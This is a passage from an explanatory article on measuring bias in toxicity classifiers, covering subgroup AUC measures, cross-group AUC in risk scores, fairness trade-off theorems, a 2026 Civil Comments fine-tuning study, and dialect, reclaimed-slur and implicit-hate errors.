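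For the original ten comments, the toxic list is 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8 (variance 0.012), and the non-toxic list is 0.6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 (variance 0.032). The standard error is therefore √(0.012/5 + 0.032/5) ≈ 0.094, close to the 0.097 from Hanley and McNeil's formula. DeLong's method can also compare two models on the same comments, because it accounts for the errors they share.

The bootstrap, which Surana used, is slower but works for any statistic, including a power mean. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original comments, with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the statistic on the new set. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, researchers should use the same draws for both and look at the differences.

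All three methods fail when a small group has a perfect AUC. The Subgroup AUC of 1.0 in the example comes from only four pairs, but both formulas give a standard error of 0, and every bootstrap draw that contains both toxic and non-toxic comments also gives 1.0. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Another way to get a single number is to subtract the lowest group AUC from the highest. This AUC gap works for any number of groups and is easy to understand, but sampling error inflates it because the test probably overestimates the highest AUC and underestimates the lowest.

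Suppose a classifier has a true AUC of 0.85 for every group, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, chance alone would produce an average gap between the highest and lowest estimates of 0.05 with two groups, 0.12 with nine and 0.15 with twenty. Adding small groups to a test therefore makes a classifier look less fair. With nine groups, the gap would have to exceed about 0.18 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

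Real groups differ in size, so the extreme values tend to come from the smallest ones. The inflation is somewhat weaker in BPSN AUC because the groups share most of their toxic background comments, and an unusual sample of those comments moves all the values in the same direction.

A bootstrap interval around the gap doesn't solve the problem, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the test set. For the nine identical groups, the average gap across resamples would be about 0.17, even further from the true value of 0.

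Noise lowers the power mean because an underestimate counts for more than an overestimate of the same size. For the nine groups, the drop is only about 0.005. For ten groups with a true AUC of 0.80 and standard errors of 0.10, which is plausible for small communities in HateXplain, it would be roughly 0.035. That is near the low end of the 0.03 to 0.09 gains that Tchuente Mondjo reports, although noise would lower both models' results to some extent.

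A better way to estimate how much groups differ is to subtract the variance due to sampling error from the variance of all the AUCs. If the nine AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each has a standard error of 0.04, the true standard deviation is about √(0.05² − 0.04²), or 0.03. To identify the group that the classifier treats worst, a reader still needs each group's AUC, confidence interval, and numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

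## What equal AUCs do not guarantee, 2019–2026

Testing on more comments makes each group's AUC more precise, but groups with equal AUCs can still have very different error rates. Researchers in criminal justice and lending encountered this problem at about the same time as Jigsaw, because courts and banks also use scores to make decisions about people. Most of their results apply to toxicity classifiers with little change.

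### A cross-group AUC for risk scores

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending, more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and more often underestimated it for white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied, among other things, that the tool's AUC was about the same for both groups.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, explained how both sides could be right. Their measure, xAUC, compares people with different outcomes across groups:

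$$\text{xAUC}(a,b) = P(R_1^a > R_0^b)$$

Here $R_1^a$ is the score of a random person from group $a$ who did not reoffend, and $R_0^b$ is the score of a random person from group $b$ who did. A higher score means lower predicted risk. If reoffenders correspond to toxic comments and white defendants to the background, xAUC(black, white) corresponds to BPSN AUC and xAUC(white, black) to BNSP AUC. Kallus and Zhou subtract one from the other to get a single measure of disparity.

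They trained a logistic regression on the records of 6,167 defendants in the COMPAS data, without using COMPAS's own scores, and tested it on 30% of the records. The last column of this table is explained below.

| Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Share of pairs in the right order | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 0.737 | 44% |
| white | white | 0.701 | 11% |
| black | white | 0.604 | 18% |
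| white | black | 0.813 | 27% |

The model ranked people about equally well within each group, though slightly better among black defendants. Across groups, it ranked a white non-reoffender as safer than a black reoffender in 81% of pairs, but a black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender in only 60%. Both figures have standard errors of about 2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. Kallus and Zhou also report that the score was well calibrated within each group.

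A second model, trained specifically to rank people, had almost the same cross-group values (0.599 and 0.827). On census data, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes ranked high-earning black people above low-earning white people in 86.5% of pairs, and high-earning white people above low-earning black people in 94.4%.

### How overall AUC hides the difference

Kallus and Zhou prove that overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group values:

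$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} P(a \mid \text{did not reoffend})\,P(b \mid \text{reoffended})\;\text{xAUC}(a,b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are the same group, xAUC is the ordinary AUC within that group. Pinned AUC is an average of the same kind, but its weights depend on how the tester builds the mixture rather than on how common each kind of pair is in the data.

Other values in Kallus and Zhou's results imply that about 62% of the non-reoffenders and 71% of the reoffenders were black. Multiplying these shares gives the last column of the table, and the weighted average is 0.73. A reader who saw only this average could not tell that one of its four components is 0.60 and another is 0.81.

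The effect is much stronger for a small group. In Civil Comments, about 3,100 of the 144,000 toxic comments and roughly 8,000 of the 1.66 million non-toxic ones mention gay or lesbian people. Pairs of a non-toxic comment about this group and a toxic background comment therefore make up about 0.5% of the pairs used to compute overall AUC. If BPSN AUC for the group fell from 0.95 to 0.50, overall AUC would drop by about 0.002.

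The shares above imply that the odds of reoffending in this data were about 1.5 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Kallus and Zhou caution that xAUC does not account for such differences in base rates, because it samples reoffenders and non-reoffenders separately. Anyone who calls the disparity unfair is therefore assuming that a random black non-reoffender and a random white non-reoffender should face similar risks of misranking, however common reoffending is in each group.

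Kallus and Zhou also tried to remove the disparity by stretching the black defendants' scores along a curve. This brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered overall AUC by only 0.013. The AUC within each group stayed the same, because the curve kept the black defendants in the same order. But the adjusted scores were no longer estimates of probability, and Kallus and Zhou present the exercise to illustrate how much distortion equal xAUCs would require. They doubt that such an adjustment is right for scores that support human decisions.

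### Accurate scores with a low BPSN AUC

A small example shows how calibration can produce the same pattern in a toxicity classifier. Suppose the classifier gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and both are accurate in both sets of comments: 20% of the comments scored 0.2 are toxic, and 80% of those scored 0.8. The only difference is that 10% of background comments score 0.8, compared with 50% of subgroup comments. With 1,000 comments in each set and a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

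| | Background | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Comments scored 0.8 | 100, of which 80 toxic | 500, of which 400 toxic |
| Comments scored 0.2 | 900, of which 180 toxic | 500, of which 100 toxic |
| Base rate | 26% | 50% |
| FPR | 20 of 740, or 2.7% | 100 of 500, or 20% |
| TPR | 80 of 260, or 31% | 400 of 500, or 80% |

With only two possible scores, the formula for yes-or-no answers gives the AUCs:

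$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.308 - 0.200}{2} = 0.55 \qquad \text{BNSP AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.800 - 0.027}{2} = 0.89$$

The background AUC is 0.64, the Subgroup AUC is 0.80, and both AEGs are positive. Comments about the group score higher than background comments with the same label, but no score overstates how likely a comment is to be toxic. Yet a reader going by Borkan and colleagues' simulations would conclude from these values that all comments about the group score too high.

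The same doubt applies to the 2019 results for Perspective. Across the 13 groups in the test of short comments, the newer model's BPSN AUC tends to fall as the group's base rate rises, with a correlation of about −0.86. BPSN AUC alone does not show whether this pattern comes from a calibrated classifier or from one that had learned to treat identity words as signs of toxicity. The second kind could also produce it, because it would learn this most strongly from the words that appear most often in abuse.

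### Unequal burden or accurate prediction

On one reading, the classifier in the example is unfair because it places an unequal burden on people who have done nothing wrong. A harmless comment about the group is about seven times as likely to be flagged as a harmless comment about anything else, because other people write abusive comments about the group, which the harmless commenter cannot control.

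On the other reading, the classifier is working properly. Of the comments it flags, 80% are toxic in both sets, so a moderator can trust a flag equally in either. To equalise the FPRs by lowering the subgroup's to 2.7%, the site would have to ignore about 86% of the flags on comments about the group, choosing them at random because the comments all have the same score. This would spare about 86 harmless comments but let through 346 toxic ones. The subgroup's TPR would fall from 80% to 11%, well below the background's 31%, and members of the group would probably bear much of the harm.

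In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied a similar trade-off in decisions about which defendants to release before trial. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they found that the conflict between public safety and common fairness criteria can be large in practice.

Calibration alone is a weak defence of a low BPSN AUC, however. A classifier could ignore everything in a comment except whether it mentions gay people, giving 0.28 to every comment that does and 0.08 to every comment that doesn't. These scores are roughly the base rates of toxicity in Civil Comments, so the classifier would be calibrated on both sets. But every harmless comment about gay people would outscore every toxic comment about anything else, making its BPSN AUC 0. Its Subgroup AUC would be 0.5, because all comments about gay people would get the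 same score. To defend a low BPSN AUC as accurate prediction, a developer would also have to show that the classifier makes good use of the rest of the comment.

The defence also depends on the labels being accurate. A classifier is calibrated to what raters called toxic, so if they were too quick to call comments about a group toxic, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would repeat their error.

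### Why no score satisfies both

The conflict is not specific to these numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might meet. For toxicity, these are:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the comments in each group with a given score, that share is toxic.
- **Balance for the negative class:** non-toxic comments have the same average score in every group.
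- **Balance for the positive class:** toxic comments have the same average score in every group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of its non-toxic comments and $y$ that of its toxic ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate, so

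$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does $p/(1-p)$, and the equation can hold for both groups only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. Every toxic comment then scores 1 and every non-toxic comment scores 0.

The equation also gives the size of the imbalance. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives toxic comments an average score of 0.6 in both of two groups, with base rates of 8% and 28%. Harmless comments then average 0.035 in the first group and 0.156 in the second, about 4.5 times as high. A more accurate classifier would reduce both averages. If toxic comments averaged 0.9, harmless ones would average 0.009 and 0.039. The ratio would be the same, but far fewer harmless comments would come near a typical threshold.

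A second theorem extends the result to scores that meet the conditions approximately, which is possible only if the scores are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Both theorems apply however the scores are produced, so human moderators who estimate probabilities face the same limits. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition to give up. They note that in the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica's criticism concerned the balance conditions, while the tool's defenders pointed to calibration.

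The theorems are about average scores, so they do not directly rule out a calibrated classifier with equal AUCs across groups. But when base rates differ, they do rule out a calibrated but imperfect classifier that satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. Equal error rates at every threshold would give the groups identical score distributions for each label, and therefore identical averages.

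### Equal areas, different error rates

Anyone who wants equal error rates still has to choose the thresholds at which they should be equal. Equal AUCs guarantee equal error rates only at some unknown point where the groups' ROC curves cross. Vogel and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that lends to anyone who scores above a threshold. People who would not repay have the same distribution of scores in two groups. Among people who would repay, most of those in group 0 score above 0.80, but a few score very low. In group 1, everyone who would repay scores at least 0.5, and most are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.

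Vogel and colleagues' version of BNSP AUC compares each group's good borrowers with all bad borrowers, and it is the same for both groups. The low scorers in group 0 lose many of these comparisons, but the high scorers make up for them. A cautious bank with a threshold of 0.85 would reject 30% of the good borrowers in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. The rejection rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where both are 20%. At that threshold, the bank would also lend to about 25% of the bad borrowers, which it might not be able to afford.

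If these were toxicity scores, a site that removed only comments scoring above 0.85 would catch 70% of the abuse aimed at one group and 40% of the abuse aimed at the other, even though the two groups have equal BNSP AUCs. Sites that remove comments automatically tend to need thresholds this high to limit false alarms.

Vogel and colleagues' solution is to require equality at chosen points. For toxic comments, they define

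$$\Delta_G(\alpha) = \text{ROC}_{G_0,G_1}(\alpha) - \alpha.$$

It takes the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of the toxic comments in group 0 exceed, and subtracts $\alpha$ from the share of toxic comments in group 1 that exceed the same threshold. In the example, with good borrowers in place of toxic comments, the threshold of 0.85 gives 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, and the threshold of 0.72 gives 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. A second quantity, $\Delta_H(\alpha)$, is the same difference for the other label.

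If group 0 is the background and group 1 is the subgroup, the Positive AEG is the average of $\Delta_G(\alpha)$ over all values of $\alpha$, so positive and negative differences can cancel out.

Training maximises the model's overall AUC minus a penalty for each chosen point at which $\Delta_G$ or $\Delta_H$ is not zero. Vogel and colleagues say that requiring equality at every point would often ruin the ranking, so they apply the penalty only in the range of thresholds that matters for the decision. They prove that a few closely spaced points are enough to keep the differences small between those points, provided the score distributions have no flat or very steep parts.

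They tested this on the COMPAS data with a small neural network. Without a constraint, the network made more ranking errors for African-American non-reoffenders than for others. A constraint on BPSN AUC made the areas under the two curves almost equal, but the network still made slightly more of these errors in the top quarter of the scores, where a court might set a threshold for denying bail. Penalties at $\alpha = 1/8$ and $\alpha = 1/4$ aligned the groups' score distributions throughout that range, with little loss of overall AUC.

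On census income data, the unconstrained network tended to rank low-earning men above high-earning women. Equalising the two xAUCs corrected this on average but introduced a small bias against men among the highest scores. The constraint at chosen points avoided the new bias but reduced accuracy more noticeably.

This method fits the first of the two readings, because it equalises error rates instead of preserving calibration. When base rates differ, equal error rates at a threshold make a flag less likely to be correct in the group with less toxicity.

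### A test on Civil Comments, 2026

In May 2026, Surana tested whether training methods that raise BPSN AUC also improve calibration and error rates. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 160,000 comments in three ways. Standard training weights all comments equally. Reweighted training gives more weight to comments with rare combinations of identity and label, such as toxic comments about Jews. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups on which the model does worst.

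For comments that mention white people, the results were:

| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error rate minus background error rate, threshold 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comments above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

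Reweighting was a clear success only on BPSN AUC, which rose for all eight identity groups in the test. BNSP AUC fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it. Subgroup AUC hardly changed, so the model had not become better at telling toxic from harmless comments about a group. Reweighting had mostly shifted the group's scores relative to the background, which reduces one kind of cross-group error but increases the other.

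The calibration gap is the group's calibration error minus the background's. To calculate each error, Surana sorts the comments into 15 score ranges, measures how far the average score in each range is from the share of toxic comments, and averages the differences. The gap tripled with reweighting. It fell almost to zero with Group DRO, but only because calibration on the background became nearly as bad as on the group. The background's error was 0.118, compared with 0.010 under standard training.

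BPSN AUC mostly hides the change shown in the last two rows of the table. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but it pushed a few of them close to 1. One was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", whose score rose from 0.68 to 0.99. BPSN AUC is an average over all harmless comments about the subgroup, so even if 3.8% of them outscored every toxic background comment, those comments would lower it by at most 0.038, and the improvement among the other comments was much larger.

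Surana argues that any system that acts automatically on very high scores would remove these comments. That is true if the site keeps its old threshold. But a site that adopted a new model would normally choose a new threshold for it, and the study does not compare the models at thresholds that flag the same share of all comments.

Surana also tried two remedies on already trained models. Setting a separate threshold for each identity barely changed the standard model's error gap for white people (from 0.199 to 0.197) and increased it for Muslims (from 0.093 to 0.112). The second remedy left the comments with the least certain scores to human moderators. When moderators took 30% of all comments, the standard model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But its error rate on the remaining comments about white people was still 11 percentage points above the background rate, because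 many of the errors had confident scores.

All these results come from small subgroups. The test set had 276 comments that mention white people, 247 for Muslims, 129 for gay or lesbian people and 83 for Jews. The published percentages imply that about 183 of the 276 were harmless, so the 3.8% above 0.99 is seven comments, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The figures for Muslims and for gay or lesbian people come from five and four comments. Surana also assigned each comment only to the first identity it mentioned, which leaves out most of the evidence on comments about several groups.

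Small samples also distort the calibration gap, because random variation within each score range always adds to the error. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) introduced a calibration measure less affected by sample size, since earlier ones made it hard to compare groups of different sizes. If scores were spread evenly over the 15 ranges, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.07 on 276 comments and 0.13 on 83, but only 0.01 on the 18,217 background comments. Real scores cluster near 0, which makes the effect somewhat weaker.

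The standard model's gap of 0.077 could therefore be mostly noise, and Surana's bootstrap intervals do not correct for this. The rise to 0.232 is stronger evidence because both models scored the same comments and the increase is about twice the expected noise.

### The case against AUC and a reply

While these researchers looked for better ways to use AUC, others questioned whether it should be so central. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) examined tools that American government agencies use to assess prisoners, families and school students. Three of its five authors worked at the American Civil Liberties Union.

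PATTERN sorts people in federal prisons into four risk levels and affects how soon they can leave. In 2020, the Department of Justice called it racially neutral because its AUC was nearly equal across racial groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reject this inference for the reason Kallus and Zhou gave: equal AUCs within groups do not measure how the groups' scores compare with each other. They add that the department has changed the cut-offs between risk levels several times, once partly to reduce racial disparities. Moving the cut-offs can affect who is released early without changing the AUC.

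Their broader objection is that a threshold always implies a judgement about costs, and that AUC conceals this judgement. The best threshold is the point on the ROC curve whose slope is

$$\frac{\text{number of non-toxic comments} \times \text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{number of toxic comments} \times \text{cost of a miss}}.$$

(Their printed version swaps the two numbers.) On a forum where 8% of comments are toxic and both kinds of error are equally bad, this slope is 11.5. The curve is usually that steep only in a short stretch near its left end, but AUC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 1. Two classifiers can therefore have very different AUCs because they differ at thresholds that nobody would use.

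They also show that a classifier with a higher AUC can make more mistakes. In one of their examples, two classifiers rank the same ten cases. The first has an AUC of 0.84 and gets 60% of the cases right at the threshold, while the second has an AUC of 0.64 and gets 80% right.

In criminal justice, *Forks Over Knives* (2020) considers AUC appropriate only if the goal is to rank people correctly, and warns that AUC can mislead when ROC curves cross. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, a "high-risk" flag is correct about 70% of the time when half of the people reoffend, but only about 10% of the time when 3% do.

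In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), Baker, Bosch and colleagues, who build and study predictive models in education, replied that agencies do misuse AUC but argued that most of the criticisms apply to any measure used on its own. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, does not measure calibration either, and it depends heavily on the base rate. On Civil Comments, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate. A disagreement between AUC and accuracy is therefore not evidence against AUC.

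They also point out that developers need a single number to choose one model from many, because a set of ROC curves usually has no overall winner. If only some thresholds matter, developers can use partial AUC, which measures the area under part of the curve.

Baker and colleagues have the better argument on accuracy, but their defence is weaker on fairness. They concede that choosing a model by AUC does little to prevent it from working well for one group and badly for another, and reply that the same is true of every common performance measure that doesn't penalise differences between groups. But an agency that reported the false positive rate for each racial group at its actual cut-offs would reveal a disparity that equal AUCs don't show.

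The two papers differ less than their titles suggest, since both recommend using several measures and choosing them to fit the decision. Baker and colleagues read their opponents as wanting to abolish AUC, but Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that the right measures for a task may or may not include it.

Baker and colleagues also mention ABROCA, the total area between two groups' ROC curves. It counts every difference as positive, whichever curve is higher, so differences don't cancel as they do in Vogel and colleagues' example. However, it compares curves calculated within each group, so it would be close to zero in Dixon and colleagues' simulation of inflated scores for "short". It can replace a comparison of Subgroup AUCs but not BPSN or BNSP AUC.

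### When a threshold-free measure fits

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues mostly criticise agencies that set their own thresholds and could report the error rates at those thresholds. Jigsaw could not do this, because each site chose its own threshold. A developer comparing models before setting a threshold also needs a measure that covers a range of thresholds.

A threshold-free measure also suits sites that only sort comments for review. If moderators read only the top of the queue, partial AUC is better, because the order of the comments they never reach has no effect. Baker and colleagues add two more cases: sites that take different actions at several thresholds, and developers who plan to set a separate threshold for each group later and so need a model that works well across a range of thresholds.

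A site that uses a fixed threshold needs each group's error rates at that threshold instead of AUCs, and a site that shows scores to users as probabilities also needs to check calibration within each group.

The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. In Surana's figures for comments about white people, the reweighted model has a BPSN AUC of 0.884, against 0.780 for the standard model. A site that sorts comments into a queue would prefer the reweighted model if it mainly wants to avoid ranking harmless comments about white people above toxic background comments. A site that automatically removes every comment scoring above 0.9 would prefer the standard model, which would delete about one of the 183 harmless comments instead of 19.

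## What counting identity mentions leaves out, 2019–2025

The tests so far, whether they use AUCs or error rates, sort comments by the identities they mention and treat the raters' labels as correct. A classifier can do well on such a test and still penalise people for how they write, or repeat the raters' mistakes.

### Bias against authors

A few months after Jigsaw published its measures, Sap, Card and colleagues pointed out in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that earlier work on bias in hate speech data had looked only at explicit mentions of identity. They instead studied African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans, though many don't use it in every setting or at all. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though AAE speakers understand the second sentence as non-toxic.

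Sap and colleagues took two sets of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more often workers had called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first set) or abusive (0.35 in the second). The researchers then trained a neural network on each set and counted its false positives on other tweets from the same set:

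| Training data | Label given by mistake | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy did not reveal the problem. The first network's accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because workers had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the network classified them the same way.

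The networks also rated tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The first network gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. Nobody had labeled these tweets for toxicity, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that neither group's tweets were more toxic on average.

The evidence against Perspective was weaker. Its scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled sets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found evidence of racial bias against AAE with every one.

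A group's style of humour can cause the same error. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) quote one of the tweets in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*. It begins "So proud of this bitch" and congratulates another performer on a television appearance. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, which builds solidarity and prepares people for real insults from outsiders.

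The comparison with white nationalists combines two errors, scoring harmless tweets too high and scoring politely worded racist tweets too low. An account's average score also doesn't show how many of its harmless tweets a site would remove.

Neither kind of bias has to appear in the 2019 measures as a gap for black or gay people. "I saw his ass yesterday" mentions no identity, so it is in the background for every group, whoever wrote it. Suppose the background contains 1,000 harmless comments, 50 of them in AAE. A classifier scores 23 of those 50 above every toxic comment, which is close to the 46.3% error rate above, and ranks everything else perfectly. The results are:

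| Subgroup | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention black people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.977 |
| Comments that mention Christians | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.977 |
| Harmless comments in AAE | – | 0.54 | – |

The small drop in the first two rows is the same for every identity group, so comparing groups would not show it. The drop appears in BNSP AUC, where a low score normally indicates missed toxicity, but the actual errors are false positives. The bias is obvious in the third row, which applies the BPSN formula to dialect.

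### Broad groups and people who belong to several

Even when a comment mentions an identity, the category it is counted under may be too broad. A group's BPSN AUC is an average over its harmless comments, so high results for most of them can hide low results for the rest. If 900 harmless comments about LGBTQ people have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and another 100, all containing the word "gay", have one of 0.55, the category's BPSN AUC is 0.91.

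*Lost in Moderation* found such a difference in its audit of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. In one experiment, the researchers replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and measured the change in score. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their majority versions, while the difference for the broader LGBTQ+ label was 0.05.

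A low AUC for comments about people who belong to two groups, such as black women, can be hidden in the same way, because other comments usually make up most of both subgroups. Suppose 40 of 1,000 harmless comments about women are about black women, and the BPSN AUC is 0.60 for those 40 and 0.95 for the rest. The BPSN AUC for the female subgroup would be 0.936.

Testing each combination separately would be difficult because the 24 identity options in Civil Comments make 276 pairs, many of which would have too few comments. Templates can supply any combination, but only in phrasings their designers thought of.

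A black woman who works against online hate told Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) that the abuse she gets is "racialised and gendered". Their test, *HateCheck*, nevertheless covers seven groups one at a time, and they suggest adding combinations of groups. *Lost in Moderation* also leaves combinations to later work.

### Reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and implicit hate

Comments about a single group can also differ in ways that confuse a classifier. Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it among themselves without hostility. People who object to hate speech often quote it, which is one form of counterspeech. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or open threats. A classifier that relies on individual words will tend to score reclaimed slurs and quoted hate speech too high and implicit hate too low.

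To test for such errors, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. They then wrote 29 sets of short test cases, 3,728 in total, and had five annotators check each case. In December 2020, they ran the cases through Perspective's score for identity attacks, with a threshold of 0.5. Some of the results were:

| Kind of statement | Example | Correct label | Share correct |
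|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising | "[Group] are scum" | hateful | 98.6% |
| Implicitly derogatory | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | hateful | 85.0% |
| Hateful, with a slur | "You are just a [slur] to me" | hateful | 66.0% |
| Neutral | "I live with two [group]" | non-hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive | "I love [group]" | non-hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | a slur used in a friendly or proud way | non-hateful | 28.4% |
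| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | non-hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | non-hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective misclassified all 51 reclaimed uses of the n-word and two anti-gay slurs. But on the template cases, which differ only in the group they name, its accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. Comparing groups would therefore have shown almost no bias, even though the classifier flagged most statements objecting to hate.

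The test used the identity attack score, so its figures don't apply directly to the toxicity score. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

*Lost in Moderation* gives a worse picture of implicit hate. The researchers tested the five services on four datasets, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts in each. One was ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated set of mostly implicit hate. The results for three services on ToxiGen and on HateXplain, with its more explicit social media posts, were:

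| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |

Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked most pairs correctly, but it scored most of the hateful texts below the threshold. HateCheck's implicit cases are probably easier because they name the group and use crude comparisons. One ToxiGen text ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race.

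If raters don't count such a text as a mention of black people, it becomes a toxic background comment. Its low score reduces BPSN AUC for every identity group, because harmless comments about those groups score higher. Missed racism would therefore look like false positives on comments about Muslims, women and every other group in the test.

To find out why the services failed, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 missed hateful texts. Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed language made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Google's or Perspective's, although 23% of Perspective's fell into a separate category for slurs. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses.

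*Lost in Moderation* compares groups using Pinned AUC, which it calls the most reliable threshold-free measure for the purpose. The paper it cites for this claim, by Borkan and colleagues, introduced the replacement for Pinned AUC. Pinned AUC combines both kinds of error, so Perspective's score of 0.73 for LGBTQ people on ToxiGen doesn't show which kind lowered it.

BPSN and BNSP AUC separate the two kinds of error, but they don't show which comments are responsible. Suppose every toxic background comment scores 0.80, every harmless one scores 0.20, and the comments about gay people are:

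| Comments about gay people | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary | 90 | 0.10 |
| Harmless, with reclaimed slurs | 10 | 0.90 |
| Toxic, explicit | 80 | 0.85 |
| Toxic, implicit | 20 | 0.15 |

The classifier handles ordinary comments and explicit abuse perfectly but gets every reclaimed slur and every implicit attack wrong. From its BPSN AUC of 0.90, BNSP AUC of 0.80 and Subgroup AUC of 0.90, a reader might wrongly conclude that it is slightly worse on comments about gay people in general. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix these errors. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the reclaimed slurs (at least 0.90) would let through all the abuse, and one low enough to catch the implicit attacks (below 0.15) would flag every harmless background comment.

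A second classifier that gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to ten randomly chosen harmless comments about gay people would have the same BPSN AUC. Its errors would be spread across many kinds of comment, whereas the first classifier would block every comment phrased in a particular way.

### When raters make the same mistake

A test can detect these errors only if its labels are correct, and raters who see a comment without its context may judge a reclaimed slur as the classifier does. Díaz and colleagues argue that such a comment may look the same to an outsider as ordinary rudeness. Even a rater who knows the context may wrongly assume that the comment would drive somebody out of the conversation.

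In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues showed that context changes the labels. One set of workers saw only the text, another also saw an estimate of its dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For AAE tweets, the answers were:

| Information shown | "Could be offensive to anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
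| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other three drops were. About three quarters of the workers were white. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the new labels aren't necessarily correct. Garg and colleagues warn that information about a speaker can also make labels worse by triggering prejudices that a rater wouldn't otherwise have acted on.

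Raters' beliefs also affect their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study that Sap also led, found that conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAE toxic. A test set labeled mainly by such raters would therefore mislabel some anti-Black language as non-toxic and some harmless AAE as toxic.

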